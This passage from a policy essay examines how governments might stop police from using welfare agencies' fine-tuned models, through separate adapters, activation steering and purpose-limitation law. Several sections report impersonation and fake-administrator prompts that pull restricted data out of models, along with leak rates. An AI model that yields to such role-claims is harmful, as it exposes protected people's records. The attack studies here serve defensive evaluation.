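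The greater worry for individuals is that someone could tell whether a particular document was in the training data. If the data came from files on suspects, just confirming that a person's file was included could harm them. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this on the court cases and got an AUC of 0.69 with the right key. Without the key, the AUC was 0.63 for the adapter trained on masked text. It fell to 0.50 when they instead trained the locked-out adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights. The noise often makes a model less useful, but a ministry that expects other agencies to use its adapter has good reason to accept that.

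### Steering one model to withhold information

Other methods leave the information accessible to the model and try to control its answer. Two of them work on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while producing an answer.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, compared models' hidden states when the same question came with different permission levels. The states formed distinct groups, and a few directions accounted for most of the difference. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions explained 80% of it. Their software learns these directions and an adjustment for each permission level, then shifts the hidden states when a user asks a question so that the model gives only the permitted details.

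They tested it on about 16,000 documents from a medical-system dataset, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. The model received a passage that included details the user was not allowed to know. Without controls, it disclosed restricted information about 97% of the time. Written rules in the prompt cut that to 9% on one model but only to 42% on another. The adjustment cut the rates to 0.0% and 2.5%. When attackers told the model to pretend that they had administrator rights, the adjusted model leaked 1% of the time. Its answers stayed about as accurate as without controls.

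Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do something similar without extra training. They average the hidden states for each department's questions to get an anchor for that department. If a new question is near the user's anchor, the model answers normally. If it is very far away, the software refuses. If it is in between, the software pushes the hidden states towards the user's anchor and away from the others.

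On synthetic questions about a company with five departments, this reduced violations to between 0.5% and 0.9%. Attackers who impersonated someone in another role still succeeded 8% to 10% of the time. At the 10% rate, if attempts were independent, a person who tried twenty such prompts would have nearly a nine in ten chance of getting through at least once. The violation rate is based on restricted terms in the answers, so it could miss a leak phrased differently. The test used single questions, so it did not cover conversations in which someone collects information one fact at a time.

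In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained the permissions into the model, using a single adapter that learned what each of 20 roles in an organisation may ask. The best version, which only decided whether to allow a request, was right 90% of the time. Versions that wrote the answers allowed 24% to 50% of unauthorised requests.

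These models were good at rejecting roles that didn't exist in the organisation. When a role was real but lacked permission, the versions that wrote answers refused only 50% to 76% of the time. That is a serious weakness for a government platform, because the detective asking about Ana's household would be a real official with a real account. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that separate adapters for each department might reduce leaks, but they did not test this.

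| Method | Test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: adjust hidden states | Medical documents in the prompt | Leaks in 0.0% and 2.5% of answers on two models |
| Zhang and colleagues: steer towards anchors | Synthetic questions about a company | 0.5% to 0.9% violations, and 8% to 10% of impersonation attacks succeeded |
| Almheiri and colleagues: train roles into one adapter | Questions from 20 roles, partly synthetic | 24% to 50% of unauthorised requests granted by models that write answers |

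The tests differ too much for the percentages to rank the methods, but even the best result shows weaker protection than an ordinary program that never gives the model a forbidden record. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe their method as strengthening existing access controls, not replacing them.

Steering is more useful where a program can't separate permitted from forbidden information, as in Ana's message about her brother. A caseworker needs to know that another adult lives in the flat but not that he has been in prison. Software that adjusted the answer could include the household change and leave out the rest. An occasional failure would matter less here because the caseworker could lawfully read the message anyway.

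### Users, operators and the base model

Separate adapters give good protection between users. Based on evidence from the court cases, a person with the wrong adapter learns little or nothing from the other agency's training data, and clever prompts don't change which adapter the software attaches. Steering has not matched this protection so far.

Separate adapters give little protection against whoever runs the platform. An administrator who holds every adapter can attach the benefits adapter to a police account by changing a setting. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the system's policies, and the proof by Jayaraman and colleagues also depends on the system around the model following its rules. In a government, the most likely threat is an instruction from above, which the administrator may be legally obliged to follow. An adapter the size of a few phone photographs is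 also much easier to hand over than a full model. The police could encrypt their adapter and keep the key, but the server has to decrypt it to use it, and the operator can usually copy it then.

The scheme doesn't cover the records themselves. If the police obtain Ana's file by a legal order, an officer can put it in a prompt, and the base model can, without the benefits adapter, summarise it, compare it with other files and suggest where her brother might be. As general models improve, the adapter offers less skill that the police couldn't get elsewhere, so it needs protecting mostly for whatever it memorised about claimants.

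### Separate models and separate hardware

Alternatively, each side could have its own full model. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) argues that a separate model for each access level may perform poorly because each has less data to train on. This is a fair objection to splitting an organisation into dozens of levels, but it applies equally to using one adapter per level. A government separating welfare from security needs only two models, and both can start from the same base.

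Hu and colleagues called it prohibitively expensive to run many full copies of GPT-3, and processors with enough memory for a large model are still a bigger expense than storage. But the case for adapters rests on numbers like a hundred. With a model of GPT-3's size and only two agencies, the comparison is less dramatic:

| Arrangement | Model storage | What lets the police use the benefits version |
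|---|---|---|
| One model fine-tuned on both agencies' data | 350 GB | Nothing further; they already have it |
| One base model with two adapters | 350 GB and about 70 MB | A changed setting |
| Two full copies on one platform | 700 GB | A changed setting |
| Two full copies on separate hardware, with separate staff | 700 GB | The ministry hands over a copy |

A second full copy on the same platform doubles the storage and is barely any safer, because the same administrators control both copies. Separate staff and machines provide the protection. Someone at the ministry would then have to export the benefits model to give it to the police, and could ask for a legal basis first. This requires a second set of processors, which may stand idle while the other side's are overloaded, and a second team to maintain them.

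A government can combine the two approaches by installing the same open-weight base model on two sets of machines and letting each side train its own adapters. The government then pays only once for the model's language skills, and the police never hold the benefits adapter. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) criticises adapters because withholding some of them undermines the point of an open release, and because distributing them securely gets harder as access levels multiply. Neither problem is serious for two agencies that don't intend to publish their adapters.

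Within each side, adapters work well for separating smaller groups, such as housing and child benefit, where giving each its own machines would be wasteful. A fault would still expose claimants' details to the wrong office, but that office would not have the power to arrest them.

Government trials would be more convincing than the laboratory results. Jayaraman and colleagues open with the example of agencies that grade their files by security clearance, but they tested their designs on public datasets. The other adapter tests used public websites, court judgments and old emails. Before joining a shared platform, a ministry could repeat the hidden-name attack on its own benefits adapter, using real claims and testers who have no other access to them. It should also have an administrator attach the adapter to a police account without permission, to see whether anyone notices.

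## The proposal to bind trained models to a purpose

Separate adapters keep one agency from accessing what another agency's model has learned, but only while the platform's operators want them to. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the public law scholar Ruschemeier, proposes a legal rule that would apply to a model wherever it was used. They circulated the paper in January 2024 and published it in a law journal in 2025.

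### From patients' voices to an insurer's hotline

In their example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer recordings of their speech, and researchers use the recordings to train a model that detects depression. The patients agree because the model might improve diagnosis. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline to decide which applicants are a bad risk. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars, reports that a company already offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by voice.

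Their argument that European law leaves this sale uncontrolled has four steps:

1. Data protection law covers only personal data, meaning information about people whom someone can identify.
2. A trained model can be anonymous even if its training data was not. If the hospital uses methods such as differential privacy, the weights may reveal nothing about any one patient.
3. Purpose limitation therefore stops applying. The hospital could not lawfully give the insurer the patients' named recordings for this purpose, but it can sell what the model learned from them.
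4. The sale can still do harm, mostly to people who were never patients, because the model estimates the mental health of anyone who calls the insurer.

Mühlhoff calls the harm in the last step a violation of "predictive privacy", since the insurer infers the information without needing a leak or theft. The patients' consent can't justify it, because they can consent only for themselves. Data protection law applies once the insurer scores a particular caller, but a caller who refuses to be scored may not get a policy.

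Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore attach the purpose to the model. An organisation could train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes the training data was collected for. They add a rule for datasets, so that the hospital couldn't get around this by giving the insurer anonymised recordings to train its own detector. Anyone training a model would have to prove what purpose the data was collected for, even if it was now anonymous, and keep to that purpose. They cite UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised data with insurers.

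The developer would state the purpose in advance, and that purpose would bind everyone who later used, changed or republished the model. The insurer could not escape the rule by building the detector into a larger risk model that never displayed the detector's estimate. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether the law should require developers to state the purpose when they train the model or when they put it on the market. Training is the better moment for governments, because a ministry that builds a model for its own staff may never put it on the market.

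### A fraud model that the police want

Suppose the housing ministry trains a small model on its 40,000 past claims to estimate which new claims are false. The model uses thirty facts about a household, such as its rent, its income and how often it has moved, and gives each a weight. Thirty weights can hardly contain the details of 40,000 households, so the model is very probably anonymous. The police ask for a copy because they suspect that households making false claims are also more likely to hide wanted people. They can fill in the thirty facts from their own files.

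Under the proposal, the ministry would have to refuse a request to use the model to look for fugitives, because it collected the records to decide who should get housing benefit. Checking claims for fraud fits that purpose. A police unit investigating landlords who claim for invented tenants could probably use the model, because the rule ties the model to a purpose and not to an agency.

The proposal would protect people whom data protection law misses. The GDPR protects the 40,000 claimants whose records trained the model. The proposal would also protect Ana if the police wanted to use the model to score her household, even if she had never claimed anything. It would also spare the police a tool that may not work, since nobody has tested whether a model that detects false claims can find fugitives.

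But the rule would not stop the police from training a model on their own case files or from using a general language model to analyse Ana's record.

### Where European law already applies

Much of the argument depends on the second step, and regulators have made it harder to claim that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in its training data, by extracting it from the weights or by asking the model questions. The assessment must cover every method the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

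Regulators should look for evidence of how the developer selected and cleaned the data and how well the model withstood attacks, rather than accept the developer's word that it passes. A language model fine-tuned on claims could have trouble passing because it may have memorised names. The thirty-weight fraud model should pass easily.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Chiara analyses the ruling in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025). According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

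The draft includes police and intelligence services, which have legal powers, money and technical experts, among the bodies that may be able to identify people. If the law gives an organisation access to extra information, the EDPB treats that access as a means the organisation is reasonably likely to use. A fine-tuned model might therefore be anonymous for a university but personal data for detectives, who can demand claim files and compare them with the model's output. If the ministry is likely to pass data to a body that could identify people, the data counts as personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the ministry too.

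The definition of personal data could still change. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the board opposed a proposal to write parts of the court's ruling into the GDPR.

As the law stands, the result depends on the weights:

| Step | If the weights contain personal data | If the weights are anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry trains the model on claims | The GDPR applies | The GDPR applies |
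| The ministry gives the model to the police | The GDPR applies, so the ministry needs a compatible purpose or a law that authorises the transfer | No data protection rule applies |
| The police score a household | Data protection rules for police apply | Data protection rules for police apply |

So the more thoroughly a ministry removes its claimants' details from a model, the more freely it can give the model away.

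The first row also offers some protection against a ministry that trains a model at the request of the police. The EDPB's 2024 opinion doesn't analyse when training is compatible with the original purpose. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, examine this for companies that reuse customer data. They treat training, validation and use as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose, and they doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. On that reading, the ministry would need a legal justification to train a model to find fugitives. But if it trained the model to check claims and the police asked for it a year later, the training would have been lawful and the ministry could pass on an anonymous model.

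The EU's AI Act doesn't close this gap. It regulates what organisations do with high-risk systems but does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk in itself, so Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main criticism still applies, although they wrote before the act's final text appeared. If an intelligence service asked for the model instead, the service's use of it would also fall outside the act.

### General models and vague purposes

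The proposal suits a model built for one task, such as detecting depression, better than a general-purpose model. Developers train general-purpose models on text that millions of people wrote for different reasons, and sell them for almost any task. Binding these models to a narrow purpose would rule out most of what they do, while a purpose as broad as "assisting users" would not restrict them. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that promotes the use of data, has urged Britain's privacy regulator to refine how it applies purpose limitation to generative models.

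Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't say what the purpose of a general model would be. They would make developers of exceptionally large models assess and register the risks of reuse. Ruschemeier told heise online that big technology companies should have to prove where their training data came from, but said she was "not particularly hopeful".

Governments could avoid much of the problem by binding only the fine-tuned version or adapter to a purpose, and not the base model. Welfare records enter the system during fine-tuning, and the ministry knows why it collected them.

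Even with a specialised model, it is hard to decide which purposes are compatible. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier agree that the GDPR's criteria are too vague, and object that organisations apply the criteria to themselves. They haven't settled whether a new use should have to match the original purpose or only be compatible with it. They would prefer lists of permitted and prohibited uses like those in the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing health data. It permits reuse for purposes such as public health, statistics and education, and prohibits uses such as denying someone insurance.

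A list of uses for welfare models could allow a ministry to assess claims, find overpayments and produce statistics, and prohibit immigration enforcement and general policing. Organised benefit fraud would still be a borderline case, but lawmakers would have to decide it publicly in advance, instead of leaving it to an official when the police ask for the model.

### Useful reuse and the state's exemptions

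A strict rule would also prevent some good uses. The depression detector might help a crisis line notice callers in danger, and a model trained to find false claims might be adapted to find families who receive less than they should. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that purpose limitation helps research, because patients are more willing to volunteer data if they trust it will not be used against them or others. They also argue that the public benefit of medical research does not justify reuse for private gain.

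The public-benefit argument is a good answer to the insurer but not to the police, because catching criminals also benefits the public. The argument about trust is more useful here, since claimants who lose trust may stay away, as some Medicaid patients did.

A harder problem is that the state would write the exemptions. The GDPR already lets national laws authorise transfers of personal data to the police for a new purpose, and governments would probably demand the same for models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognise that states as well as companies gain power from trained models. Ruschemeier told heise online that using patients' data in law enforcement would serve an entirely different purpose, which patients could not have foreseen. But neither the paper nor the interview explains how to stop a government from exempting its own police.

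They suggest the AI Office at the European Commission as supervisor, but leave open whether it is suitable and how its powers would fit with those of national governments. The office would have little power over intelligence services.

A national constitutional court could bind a government more firmly. Germany's court could extend its re-collection test to models by asking whether the police could lawfully have collected the claims themselves to train the model. This would be a large step, because the test protects the people in the data, and an anonymous model no longer identifies them.

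A rule with exemptions would still be better than none, because a government would have to pass a law before giving the police a welfare model. Today, an official may be able to send them the model without telling anyone.

### Licences, registers and deletion orders

A ministry can restrict use through a licence without a new law. Mühlhoff told heise online that even open data needs licences that restrict its purpose. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) describes the Open Data Commons Licences, proposed by Melanie Dulong de Rosnay and Yaniv Benhamou. These licences limit the scope of use and can be combined with a data trust, a body that manages data collectively. The housing ministry could lend its fraud model to a university on similar terms.

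A licence is a weaker control on the police. The EDPB's draft guidelines don't treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. If the ministry and the police belong to the same government, a minister could change the terms, and neither is likely to sue the other. Anthropic, a separate company willing to go to court, still lost the Pentagon's business over its limits on the use of its models.

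Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's plan, anyone who trained or reused a model would first check the original purpose of its data and assess how others might misuse the model, including in ways the developer never intended. If the assessment found a high-risk use, the developer would have to enter the model in a public database, which would at least tell people that it exists. Before publishing the weights of such a model, the developer would need the supervisor's permission. The supervisor could instead require "hosted access", under which outsiders send questions to a model that stays on the developer's server, so the ministry could still refuse a police query.

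Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest building on the AI Act's database of high-risk systems. But law enforcement and immigration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section that the public can't read, which is a serious weakness in the database where policing is concerned. Ana might learn that the housing ministry has a fraud model but not that the police use it too. A more useful entry would list the model's training data, why that data was collected (which China's guidelines don't ask departments to record) and every body that holds a copy of the model.

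According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, regulators that find a model was trained unlawfully may also order the organisation to erase part of the dataset, all of it or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so regulators may consider the cost and whether retraining would be enough. Deleting one agency's adapter would therefore be easier to justify than deleting a model that several agencies share. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete models it had developed with its users' photographs.

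Deletion orders would not help if the ministry trained its fraud model lawfully and then gave it to the police, because there would be no unlawful training to correct. If the training was unlawful, a regulator could act against it, but the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to later use of a truly anonymous model. A regulator that ordered deletion would have to find every copy. Deleting the model also would not remove anyone from a list of suspects the police had already made with it.
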